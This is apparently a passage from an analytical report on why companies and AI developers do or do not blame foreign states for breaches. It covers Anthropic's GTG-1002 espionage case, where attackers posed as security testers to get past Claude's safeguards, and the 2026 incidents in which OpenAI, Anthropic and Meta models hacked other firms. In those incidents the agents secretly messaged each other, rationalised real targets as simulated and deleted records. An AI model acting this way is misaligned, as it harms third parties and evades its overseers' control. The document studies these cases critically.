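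No court reviewed this reasoning, because all four companies settled. Check Point neither admitted nor denied the findings. Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted against the settlements. They thought the SEC was second-guessing the victims of a crime and demanding details that would not have mattered to investors.

Even so, the orders fit poorly with the theory that companies like to name states. Check Point and Avaya could have blamed a foreign government, probably correctly, but left it out of their reports to investors. The most likely explanation is that naming it would have made a routine paragraph about security risks alarming. Investors who read that a state had been in the network for months might wonder what else it had found. For a company that sells protection from state hackers, B could be very large.

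Keeping quiet was also cheap. Suppose a company worth $1 billion thinks there is a 10% chance that the SEC will catch it and fine it $1 million. The expected fine is $100,000, or 0.01% of the company's value. If the company expects the words "nation state" to lower its share price by more than 0.01%, it saves money by leaving them out, ignoring lawyers' fees and any shareholder lawsuit.

Yahoo and Check Point behaved differently partly because they had different options. Yahoo was telling hundreds of millions of people that their data had been stolen, so it could hardly play the breach down, and a powerful attacker made the loss easier to excuse. Check Point could describe its intrusion so vaguely that few readers would notice it. A company probably has the most reason to name a state when the public already knows that something serious has happened.

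Whether an AI developer has reason to blame a foreign state may depend on who notices the incident first. If the medicines distributor has already told reporters that an AI agent emptied its database, the developer is in Yahoo's position and may want a culprit. If only the developer knows, it is in Check Point's position and can avoid the damage from either story by saying nothing.

### Share prices after a breach

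Economists could in principle estimate the size of B with event studies, which compare a company's share price after some news with what it would probably have been without the news. If a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, and the market rises 1% on the day of the news, the share should rise about 1.2%. If it falls 2% instead, the abnormal return is −3.2%. Averaging abnormal returns over many companies removes much of the noise.

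The most useful comparison here would be between breaches that companies blamed on states and breaches they blamed on criminals, but no published event study seems to make it. Research on breaches in general suggests why it would be hard. In *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018) found that share prices fell significantly when hackers took consumers' financial information, and that attacks had little effect otherwise. Criminals often want card numbers, while spies more often want emails and secrets, so a milder reaction to state attacks could mean only that the hackers had taken something investors worried about less.

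The comparison also needs many breaches. Suppose three-day abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. With 30 breaches blamed on states and 100 blamed on criminals, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2 points. To have the same chance of detecting a 1-point difference, they would need about 190 breaches in each group. A study could easily miss a difference of that size, which executives would care about because it amounts to $1 billion for a company worth $100 billion.

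When a company discloses a theft and blames a state on the same day, as Yahoo did, investors react to both at once. If the accusation comes much later, the share price on that day could help researchers separate its effect from that of the breach. The official accusation against Russia over NotPetya came eight months after the attack. But by then many investors had presumably guessed who was responsible, and the news also affected Merck's insurance claim, so a movement in Merck's share price that day would have been hard to interpret.

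### Which attacks security firms write about

Much of what the public knows about state hackers comes from companies that sell protection against them. For *A tale of two cybers* (2021), Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected reports on hacking that security companies and independent research centres had published. The companies concentrated on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims and neglected attacks on civil society groups, which usually can't afford expensive protection. Maschmeyer and colleagues concluded that commercial reports serve as advertising as much as intelligence.

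This finding concerns what companies choose to publish, and gives no reason to think that the published reports are false. It fits the mildest suspicion about AI developers, that they report readily only when the answer suits them. Check Point, for example, publishes research on state hackers who attack other organisations but told its own investors very little about the ones in its network.

Selective reporting may also make a false accusation easier to believe. An accusation against a state deserves more trust when states cause a larger share of incidents, but people who learn about hacking mainly from reports on foreign intelligence services could well overestimate that share. They would then trust each new accusation much more than they should, even if every report they had read was accurate.

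### The false accounts that nobody caught

None of these companies is known to have accused a state it knew to be innocent. That is weaker evidence of honesty than it sounds, because a successful lie would look like a true account. If 20 companies had each lied about a state, and each lie had an independent 5% chance of being exposed, there would be about a 36% chance that all 20 lies were still secret.

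The accounts that outsiders can check may also be true more often than the rest. Prosecutors have a reason to publicise a case in which a foreign state was responsible, as they did with Yahoo, but no agency is charged with announcing that a company accused the wrong country. Suppose 100 companies name a state and 80 of them are right. If investigators later confirm 20 of the true accounts and expose one of the false ones, outsiders can check 21 accounts, of which 20 are true. Anyone judging by those 21 would conclude that companies are right about 95% of the time, when the real figure is 80%.

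Whether a false accusation is exposed also depends partly on luck. The evidence about the outage at X came from Defense Department investigators, who looked into Rapper Bot because it had attacked some of the department's own internet addresses. If Rapper Bot's customers had not targeted the military, Musk's remark might have remained the best-known explanation of the outage. False accusations could also be overrepresented among the known cases, since journalists enjoy catching a company in a lie and correct accusations are soon forgotten.

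The SEC's settlements came from a better search, in which investigators looked at companies that the SolarWinds attack might have affected, whatever those companies had said publicly, and compared their statements with what they had known. This method can find companies that kept quiet about a real state attack, but not companies that invented one, because it starts from an attack that a state probably did carry out. To estimate how often companies falsely accuse a state, investigators would have to choose public accusations at random and examine the private evidence behind each, which no regulator appears to have tried.

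## When an AI developer names a state: Anthropic's 2025 espionage report

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. They succeeded in a handful of cases. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic's report, called the group GTG-1002. Anthropic noticed the hackers in mid-September and over the next ten days banned their accounts, warned victims and contacted the authorities.

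The hackers chose the targets, and software they had written split each attack into small tasks and passed them to Claude, which looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. They got round Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to be security staff testing a client's defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while the hackers approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack and choosing which data to take.

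If Anthropic was right about who the hackers were, a state misused Claude. Critics doubted the link to China, the estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and Anthropic's reasons for publishing. They often raised these doubts together, but Anthropic could have exaggerated what Claude did and still been right about China.

### Anthropic's reasons for naming China

Anthropic stated the link to China as fact in the report but gave no evidence for it. In a blog post of the same title, it called the link an assessment made with "high confidence". Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, later gave several of the company's reasons in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress a similar list on December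 17, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

| Reason | What it would support | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The hackers' network and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese state operations | A link to a known group | Internet addresses and other traces |
| The targets suited Chinese intelligence | A spy's motive | The targets' names |
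| The hackers kept Chinese office hours, with lunch breaks and free weekends | A salaried job in China's time zone | The times of their requests |
| They stopped for Chinese holidays | A base in China | The dates |
| Further evidence that Klein said he could not disclose | Unknown | The evidence itself |

Neither man supplied anything from the last column. Klein mentioned one holiday and Graham mentioned holidays in the plural, but neither named any.

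The targets, as Anthropic described them, are weak evidence of which state was responsible, because many governments would like to spy on technology companies and other governments. A list of the targets' names might be much stronger evidence.

The office hours are better evidence, but a private contractor could keep the same hours as an intelligence officer in the same city. Suppose investigators already think there is a 60% chance that a group works for the Chinese state. If state hackers keep such hours in 80% of campaigns and the other suspects do in only 20%, the hours raise the probability to about 86%. If the other suspects keep these hours just as often as state hackers, as Chinese companies working from nine to six or foreigners imitating them might, the probability stays at 60%.

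The overlap with earlier operations is probably the strongest piece of evidence and the one other security firms are best able to check, since many of them keep records of servers that Chinese groups have used.

Anthropic could see from the prompts that people had ordered the break-ins, but it had no such advantage in working out who employed those people. Its "high confidence" may be justified on that point too, but readers of the original report had no way to tell.

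### Nothing to search for

The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report had no indicators of compromise and that it described standard techniques that defenders could already detect. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote. Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that other organisations therefore couldn't tell whether GTG-1002 had attacked them too.

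The Stack, a technology news site, contrasts Anthropic's report with a more detailed one that the security firm Volexity published the previous month. Volexity concluded with high confidence that a hacking group with suspected links to China was using language models, and it published indicators with its analysis. In the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender says Anthropic made "bold, speculative claims" without evidence that others could verify. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied any involvement, but it presumably would have done so whether or not China was involved.

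Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but hadn't wanted to give them to the general public. Graham later told Congress that other leading AI developers were among the recipients.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. Hackers who learn which server gave them away will stop using it, and details of an intrusion can expose the victim. GTG-1002 also relied mostly on free tools that legitimate security testers use, so a list of those tools would have produced many false alarms. But Anthropic evidently had some useful indicators, or it would have had nothing to share. The hackers also knew they had been caught, because Anthropic had banned their accounts about two months before it published. A list might still have shown them which of their servers Anthropic had missed.

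Some critics found Anthropic's account implausible. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic's model if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, made a similar point to CyberScoop, arguing that a state group that wanted secrecy would probably build its own system, because a large American developer is likely to notice misuse. She suggested that the hackers had wanted Washington to see them.

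Graham gave a simpler explanation, that the hackers used an American model because it was better than what they had at home. This explanation suited Anthropic's case for keeping advanced chips from China, but it also fits the other facts better than Saade's theory does. By Graham's account, the hackers spread their work over many accounts and routed it through a network built to hide its origin, which hackers seeking attention would have had little reason to do. OpenAI and Microsoft had already reported such users in February 2024, when they announced that they had disrupted five state-affiliated groups, some of them Chinese, that were using OpenAI's services.

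So the complaint about the state link was right about the report but only partly right about Anthropic's case as a whole. Anthropic had sensible reasons for blaming a state, but it only described its evidence to the public and did not release it.

### How much Claude did by itself

heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asking why Claude would do 90% of what attackers wanted when ordinary users had to put up with flattery, refusals and invented answers. It also quotes Daniel Card, a security professional who called the whole thing "a marketing stunt". In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* (2025), Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, describes the operation as a hybrid in which people supervised the critical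 decisions, and says existing scripts could have saved the hackers about as much work as Claude did.

Anthropic had conceded part of this in the original report. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic" and that people had done the hardest part, building the software that directed Claude.

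The figure of 80 to 90% therefore depends on what one counts. Suppose the attacks took 1,000 hours of hands-on work, of which Claude did 850. If people had first spent 400 hours building the software, Claude's share of the total would be only 61%. Measuring elapsed time could give an even higher figure than Anthropic's. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result, so the human share of the time was between 1% and 14%. Anthropic said it based its estimate on the pace, number and pattern of requests but didn't publish the calculation.

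Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but listed what defenders still didn't know: which tasks AI had actually sped up, how often people had to step in, and how reliable the results were. She wanted prompts, code samples and examples of failure. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the doubters were missing the point. He considered the attacks themselves trivial but found it new and frightening that an AI had largely coordinated them.

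The critics probably had the stronger argument about the percentage, which is too loosely defined to test. This barely weakens the claim about China, because hackers employed by a state could have used Claude heavily or lightly.

### Publicity and politics

The political reaction came quickly. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) quotes Senator Chris Murphy warning that AI would "destroy us" unless Congress made regulating it a priority. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that Murphy was being manipulated by people who wanted regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage. He said Anthropic was using dubious studies to frighten people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

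LeCun's argument has more support on Anthropic's motive than on what Anthropic requested. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from rules that hurt free alternatives. It also used the report to recommend AI to security teams, arguing that the abilities that helped the hackers also make Claude valuable for defence. But Anthropic didn't ask for limits on open models in the report. A month later, Graham asked Congress for government testing of models, more sharing of threat intelligence, help for defenders, and continued export controls on advanced chips. LeCun had an interest of his own, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy on models that anyone could download.

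Naming China made the story more useful to Anthropic in Washington, where accusing a rival state can bring political support. Graham argued that American restrictions on chips had forced the hackers to use an American model, which had let Anthropic catch them. This argument would have been much weaker if Anthropic had blamed a criminal gang. But the company had described criminals misusing Claude in earlier reports, so it didn't need to blame a state to publish this one.

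The report was also awkward publicity for Anthropic, which suggests that it was not meant only as advertising. The company had to admit that outsiders had used prompts to make its product carry out espionage, and that it had taken up to two weeks from the first confirmed attack to notice. At the December hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why it had taken so long and suggested that a request to look for weaknesses should have raised an immediate alarm.

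### Who repeated the accusation, and who checked it

No government or security firm seems to have published its own evidence that GTG-1002 worked for China. But many people repeated Anthropic's conclusion, some with more certainty than others.

MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs a widely used public catalogue of hacking techniques and campaigns. Its entry, MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, attributes the operation to "a likely China nexus espionage actor". This is weaker than Anthropic's wording because "likely" leaves room for error and "China nexus" means a connection to China without specifying that the government sponsored the hackers. Malpedia's *GTG-1002*, an entry in a similar catalogue, describes the group as Chinese and state-sponsored without qualification. It adds that the campaign lasted 18 months and focused on military and energy data. Neither detail is in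 Anthropic's report, and the 18-month duration is hard to reconcile with Graham's statement that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack.

Members of Congress soon treated the accusation as a premise, though they still attributed it to Anthropic. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) presented the "high confidence" assessment as Anthropic's own, and so did Hassan and Ernst (2025), two senators who wrote to the National Cyber Director on December 2. The senators asked when Anthropic had told the government, which agencies were investigating, and whether the hackers had targeted American agencies or contractors, but not whether the government agreed that China was responsible.

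At the hearing two weeks later, Magaziner said the Chinese government had "just launched the first-ever AI-powered cyber attack against our country". Graham's written statement described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Some of those companies may well have been American, but he didn't say so. Magaziner and another Democrat, Shri Thanedar, also criticized President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. No member of either party asked Graham for the evidence behind the attribution.

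The firms and agencies that received Anthropic's indicators could presumably have told whether the traces matched earlier Chinese operations. Their silence is hard to interpret, because a recipient's agreement with Anthropic might have kept it from disclosing a mismatch, and a recipient that found a match had little reason to announce it.

### A Russian case that outsiders can test

Anthropic gave outsiders more information in its next big report on hackers, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). One case concerns a group it calls GTG-20006, which used Claude to spy on more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic wrote that its attribution was consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian intelligence hackers behind the SolarWinds attack.

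| | GTG-1002 (November 2025) | GTG-20006 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| State named | China | Russia |
| Link to a group that others already track | None in the report | Midnight Blizzard |
| Described targets | Broad types of organisation | Ukrainian officials, drone makers, embassies and others |
| Malicious software | No names | Seven names |
| Clues to individuals | None in the report | A Russian speaker's online alias |
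| Related work by another firm | None cited | A Microsoft report from July 2026 |

A security firm that finds one of the seven programs on a customer's computer can compare the case with Anthropic's description. The targets are also more informative than GTG-1002's, because few governments would take such an interest in both Ukrainian officials and the makers of parts for military drones. Anthropic also included targets that fit this pattern less well, such as a North African technology authority, so readers can judge how strong the pattern is.

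The Microsoft report describes how the hackers reached hotel guests through the companies that ran the hotels' wifi. Microsoft could study that method without access to Claude's logs, so it may have seen parts of the operation that Anthropic couldn't. But the two firms' agreement is weaker evidence if they worked from shared information, and Anthropic says it shares intelligence with industry partners. "Consistent with" is also a cautious phrase, because the same evidence can be consistent with more than one attribution.

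In the same report, Anthropic wrote that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation, because AI lets lone criminals do what once took a skilled team. In 2025 Anthropic had described GTG-1002 as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, working at a scale typical of nation states. That description is now weaker evidence of state backing than it may have seemed, though Graham's other reasons don't depend on it.

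### Why the case says little about hidden malfunctions

The GTG-1002 report is a good test of whether outsiders can verify a developer's accusation against a state, and for the most part they couldn't. It is less useful for judging whether developers blame states for what their own models did, because nothing suggests that Claude's behaviour was the real cause. By Anthropic's account, people picked the targets and approved the attacks. No critic quoted here offered evidence that the hackers didn't exist or that Claude had started the campaign by itself.

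Critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating how much Claude had done autonomously. A developer hiding a malfunction would want to make the model's part look small and the spies' part look large, so these complaints suggest that Anthropic wasn't hiding one.

Anthropic also wasn't answering a public accusation, because the public didn't know about the attacks until Anthropic reported them. It could have kept quiet, as Check Point largely did, although the victims and authorities Anthropic had warned might eventually have talked.

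The report leaves open some smaller questions about Claude's conduct. In one example, Anthropic lists creating a hidden account for later access among the actions that Claude took autonomously, before a person reviewed its work. The hackers may have asked for this, or Claude may have added it as a natural next step in a break-in. Easterly had asked for prompts, which would settle the matter. But Anthropic volunteered the detail, so it is hardly evidence of concealment.

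### Has any developer taken an accusation back?

AI developers have named states many times. Besides the cases above, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that a Chinese security operation had built a surveillance tool with AI, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Axios reports that Google said that November that Russian military hackers were using AI to write malware to use against Ukraine. No AI developer appears to have withdrawn such an accusation, but nobody keeps a public register of them, and a quiet change to a web page would be easy to miss.

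Anthropic came closest to weakening its attribution in a September 2026 report, which called the GTG-1002 operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". That sounds less certain than the earlier "high confidence", but the report used "suspected" for state groups in general, so the change was probably a matter of style.

Anthropic has corrected other claims when readers could check them. Its blog post about GTG-1002 originally said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, but the full report gave a rate of several per second. Readers could spot the mistake by comparing the two, and Anthropic fixed it the next day. In 2024 its head of security, Jason Clinton, claimed that one of its models could find complex security flaws with very simple prompts. As The Stack recounts, a researcher named Sean Heelan examined Clinton's example and pointed out that the model seemed to have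 invented both the flaw and the repair. Clinton then backed down. Heelan could check the claim because the example was public, whereas the request times and server addresses behind the accusation against China were not.

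## What developers said when their own models broke into other systems

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers had to explain break-ins that no person had ordered. Their own models had done the damage, so they might have had more reason to want a foreign culprit than a developer would in a case like the GTG-1002 campaign. None of them blamed a state. How much credit they deserve for that depends on what each company knew when it spoke and who could have contradicted it.

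### Five days without a culprit

OpenAI's agents were inside the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, from July 11 to July 13, 2026. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses OpenAI's August 5 talk at the Black Hat security conference to reconstruct the company's side of what followed. OpenAI gave a fuller account in a technical report three weeks later.

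| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Announces an attack by autonomous agents running an unknown model, and says it has told law enforcement | Doesn't know that its agents were responsible |
| July 16 or 17 | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| July 19 | | Gets an alert about its own network and traces it to a hacking test, but sees no link to Hugging Face |
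| July 20 | Says it has already replaced some of the credentials OpenAI is asking about | Finds Hugging Face credentials in its agents' files and asks Hugging Face to cancel them |
| July 21 | Welcomes the collaboration | Publicly names its own models |

Willison lists OpenAI's first inquiry under July 16, while OpenAI dates it to July 17. On either date, OpenAI was treating itself as a possible victim.

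OpenAI learned otherwise while trying to warn Hugging Face. Its staff had found the credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own attack, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. So Hugging Face had evidence pointing to OpenAI, although it isn't clear when the company noticed the server name or how it interpreted it. The name could also have meant that OpenAI was another victim.

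Nobody appears to have publicly accused a state in those five days. Hugging Face had raised two possibilities, a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and a freely downloadable model, and both assumed a hostile outsider. It had not raised the real explanation, which was that a developer was testing its own models with some safeguards switched off. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published the day before OpenAI came forward, emphasised that an agent had carried out the whole attack. It mentioned a Chinese model only because Hugging Face had used one to analyse its logs. Police or company investigators may have privately considered whether a state was responsible, but neither company has mentioned this in its main public accounts.

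OpenAI published within about a day of finding the link to its models, although it had some commercial reason to leave the question open. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* places the hack in the middle of a debate about open models, particularly Chinese ones that are cheaper than OpenAI's and almost as good. If people had kept suspecting that somebody had used an open model, the suspicion would have hurt OpenAI's competitors without OpenAI having to lie.

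### The early "investigative thesis"

OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, wrote on X in August that the "investigative thesis of that day is wildly different from what we know now". WIRED quoted the post later that month in its article on OpenAI's technical report. Read alone, the post could suggest that OpenAI first suspected somebody else of attacking Hugging Face.

The thesis must have concerned an earlier problem inside OpenAI rather than the break-in at Hugging Face, because Stuckey was answering questions about what security leaders had known around July 6, five days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. On July 4, heavy agent activity at OpenAI had knocked out Artifactory, a store of software packages. When responders looked into the outage the next day, they found an unauthorised user account and signs that somebody or something had gained an administrator's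 powers.

Stuckey did not say what the thesis was. OpenAI's other actions make it unlikely that its staff settled on a foreign intruder as the explanation, though some may have considered it because an intruder might also leave behind an unauthorised account with lasting access. On June 27, responders had already traced an earlier alert to agents taking a hacking test. On July 5 and 6, they revoked the agents' credentials and restricted what agents could ask Artifactory to do. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, which would have been odd if its security staff thought a spy was in the research network.

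More probably, they thought that agents had misused faulty software and that they had fixed it. According to Stuckey, security leaders did not yet know that the agents were secretly communicating with each other, although some employees had seen them do it. If this reading is right, OpenAI's early mistake was to underestimate its own models, and it did not involve a foreign culprit.

OpenAI's first public statement was more favorable to the company than its later ones. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the July 19 alert, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's reply to connect the alert to the attack. The statement also left out the alerts of June 27 and July 5. OpenAI took only a day to publish it and may not have linked those alerts to the attack by then.

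The less flattering details came out in stages. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described the agents' secret messages at Black Hat, after the organisers invited it to speak, rather than in a written report, as is usual for companies after such incidents. The written report followed on August 26. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) summarised the report as a series of missed warnings. Outside reviewers published their own findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

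### How Anthropic's explanation changed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and on July 30 it admitted that Claude had broken into three organisations. But Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. By Anthropic's account, its prompt had told Claude there was no internet access, but a contractor's test then provided it, so Claude reasonably took real companies for part of the exercise.

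Anthropic also pointed out that OpenAI's models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, while Claude had used a connection that somebody had left open. Anthropic's newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real, which the company gave as one reason for cautious optimism.

The July post already contained facts that didn't fit this explanation well. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious Python package, wrote in its reasoning that doing so on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that the internet wasn't real. Anthropic conceded that this fell short of ideal behaviour. It disclosed the evidence that its models were at fault, but gave that evidence less weight than the faulty test.

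A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed two problems with the models alongside the operational failure. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, Anthropic supported this with results from rerunning parts of the incidents.

| Model | Anthropic's account in July | What the reruns added by September |
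|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation | It behaved much the same when the evidence of a real target was clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Unreleased research model | It stopped once it realised that the target was real | Stopping may have been luck, because it continued in most of the reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | It knew that the target was real and continued | It attacked significantly less often after seeing signs that nobody had authorised the attack |

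The second row undercuts much of what was reassuring in the July post. The September assessment also says that Opus 4.7 deleted records belonging to the company it attacked. In July, Anthropic had said only that the model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of data.

Most of these changes made Claude look worse, as one would expect if Anthropic had leaned towards the convenient explanation in July. But most of them follow from one early decision, to take the models' written reasoning at face value. A hurried investigator with nothing at stake might have made the same decision, because reading the reasoning is quick and the reruns took weeks. The revision is therefore consistent with either a self-serving first account or an honest but hasty one.

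Anthropic had first stressed a contractor's network, but six weeks later it was also looking for a cause in how it had trained its models. It further trained a model on 80 real training tasks that models could pass by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. Neither the original model nor several models that Anthropic had released behaved as badly. Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks had contributed to the July incidents, but by September it had not found a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

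### Meta, Moonshot and the testing firm

The contractor was Irregular, which tests AI models' hacking abilities for several developers. In August, Meta had to explain a similar case. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, an article for The Information, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Mann cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Fortune (2026), Meta confirmed the story after The Information broke it.

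*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson, who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a similar way to other companies' models. The spokesperson admitted that Meta's model did it, but made the incident sound like an industry-wide nuisance that somebody else had caused.

Irregular's replies were mild. It told Reuters, according to Cyber Daily, that the cause was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed, and that the model had neither escaped from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) nor done anything sophisticated. Irregular had publicly thanked Anthropic after its announcement for its "collaboration and transparency", according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Anthropic had described the problem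 as a misunderstanding between the two firms, which is gentler than Meta's wording.

A testing firm is a convenient culprit for a developer because the mistake was real and quick to fix, and naming the firm causes no diplomatic trouble. Irregular, the testing firm, could have contradicted its clients if they had exaggerated, but it depends on AI developers for business, which gives it a reason to be polite that a foreign government doesn't have.

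Meta blamed Irregular, but Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) still wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on August 7 about the company's own safeguards. Her concerns included how Meta contained its models, whether it could spot unusual behaviour as it happened, and who had approved testing with weaker safety measures. Pointing to Irregular's mistake does not answer any of these concerns, because a developer chooses its tester and decides how closely to watch it.

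WIRED also lists Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, among the developers whose models were involved in similar episodes. Scott's short news brief, *Meta pinned its model breakout on Irregular*, identifies the model as Kimi K3. A statement by Moonshot is hard to find, so it's unclear whether the company accepted responsibility or whom it blamed. Such a statement would be a useful comparison. A foreign company that caught a Chinese model in its network might well suspect the Chinese government, so Moonshot would have reason to insist that the model had acted alone, even if it hadn't.

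### They admitted the act and argued about the cause

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all said that their own models had carried out the break-ins. They differed more over the cause.

| Developer | How the case became public | First explanation | Later explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown agent | The models were fixated on solving a test and found a flaw in another company's software | OpenAI also missed warnings, and it had trained the main model to be highly persistent |
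| Anthropic | Anthropic searched its own records | A test built by a contractor was open to the internet | The models' reasoning was biased and they were reckless |
| Meta | Unnamed sources spoke to The Information | Irregular misconfigured the test | No revised explanation found |

OpenAI's technical report describes an environment that the company ran itself, so Scott's brief is wrong to claim that all three companies' incidents happened in Irregular's sandbox and that all three blamed Irregular. OpenAI did point to some outside causes. The software flaw was in Artifactory, which another company makes. WIRED notes that OpenAI also criticised ExploitGym, the benchmark its models were taking, for including more than a hundred tasks that were impossible at the time. OpenAI argued that persistent models resort to unintended methods when they can't solve a task.

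Such explanations may well be true. Claude could not have attacked anyone over the internet if the contractor's network had been closed, and OpenAI's agents did exploit a real flaw. But they draw attention away from what matters most to customers. A hospital that uses Claude will never run Irregular's test, so it has less reason to worry about a fault in the test than about a tendency to ignore evidence and press on. Anthropic thinks the worst behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to hack anything and extra safeguards are running.

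These companies therefore did prefer an external explanation to some extent, but they blamed a contractor or supplier rather than a foreign state. If the incentive described in the incentive argument influenced them, it affected their account of why the incidents happened, but they still said which model was involved.

### Was the confession an advertisement?

Some critics think developers had little to lose by confessing, because a model that can break into a company sounds powerful. Klonick made this argument about OpenAI's apology. Scott's brief quotes Futurism, a technology news site, as saying that companies have an interest in making their models look capable of posing a real threat. The brief adds that Meta announced Muse Spark 1.2 just as the news about version 1.1 was spreading. The security blog rud.is calls the focus on hacking "commercially convenient", but sees this as a reason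 to examine OpenAI's technical claims carefully, not to dismiss them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* (2026) acknowledges that a disclosure can be both alarming and good for headlines.

OpenAI's July 21 statement gives the critics some support. While admitting that its models had broken into another firm, the company called the incident unprecedented and said that it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It also included a chart of models' hacking performance and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models.

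OpenAI first described the more capable of its two models as "pre-release", which suggests a product on its way to customers. A week later, on July 28, it said that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to exploit Hugging Face. This clarification made OpenAI's account less effective as advertising, and probably reassured regulators more than it excited buyers.

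The other companies made much less of their models' skill. Anthropic stressed that Claude had used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, and had not found any complex flaws. Irregular denied that Meta's model had done anything sophisticated. The most Anthropic could be said to have advertised in July was its newest model's good behaviour, which its own reruns later undermined. Outsiders questioned the image of a master hacker too. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University says of four accounts at other services, whose credentials OpenAI's models had also found, that in some cases "the front door was left open."

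The timing doesn't fit the advertising theory either. Meta confirmed its incident only once reporters had the story, but a company that saw the break-in as good publicity would presumably have announced it. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI also kept quiet for weeks about another case, in which its agents used a German wiki to pass messages.

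The developers also faced setbacks after disclosing the break-ins. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and any models derived from it. It also accepted slower research while it tightened its systems, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that it slowed its development of frontier models. Attorneys general from 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but that began in April, so it was not a result of the July disclosures.

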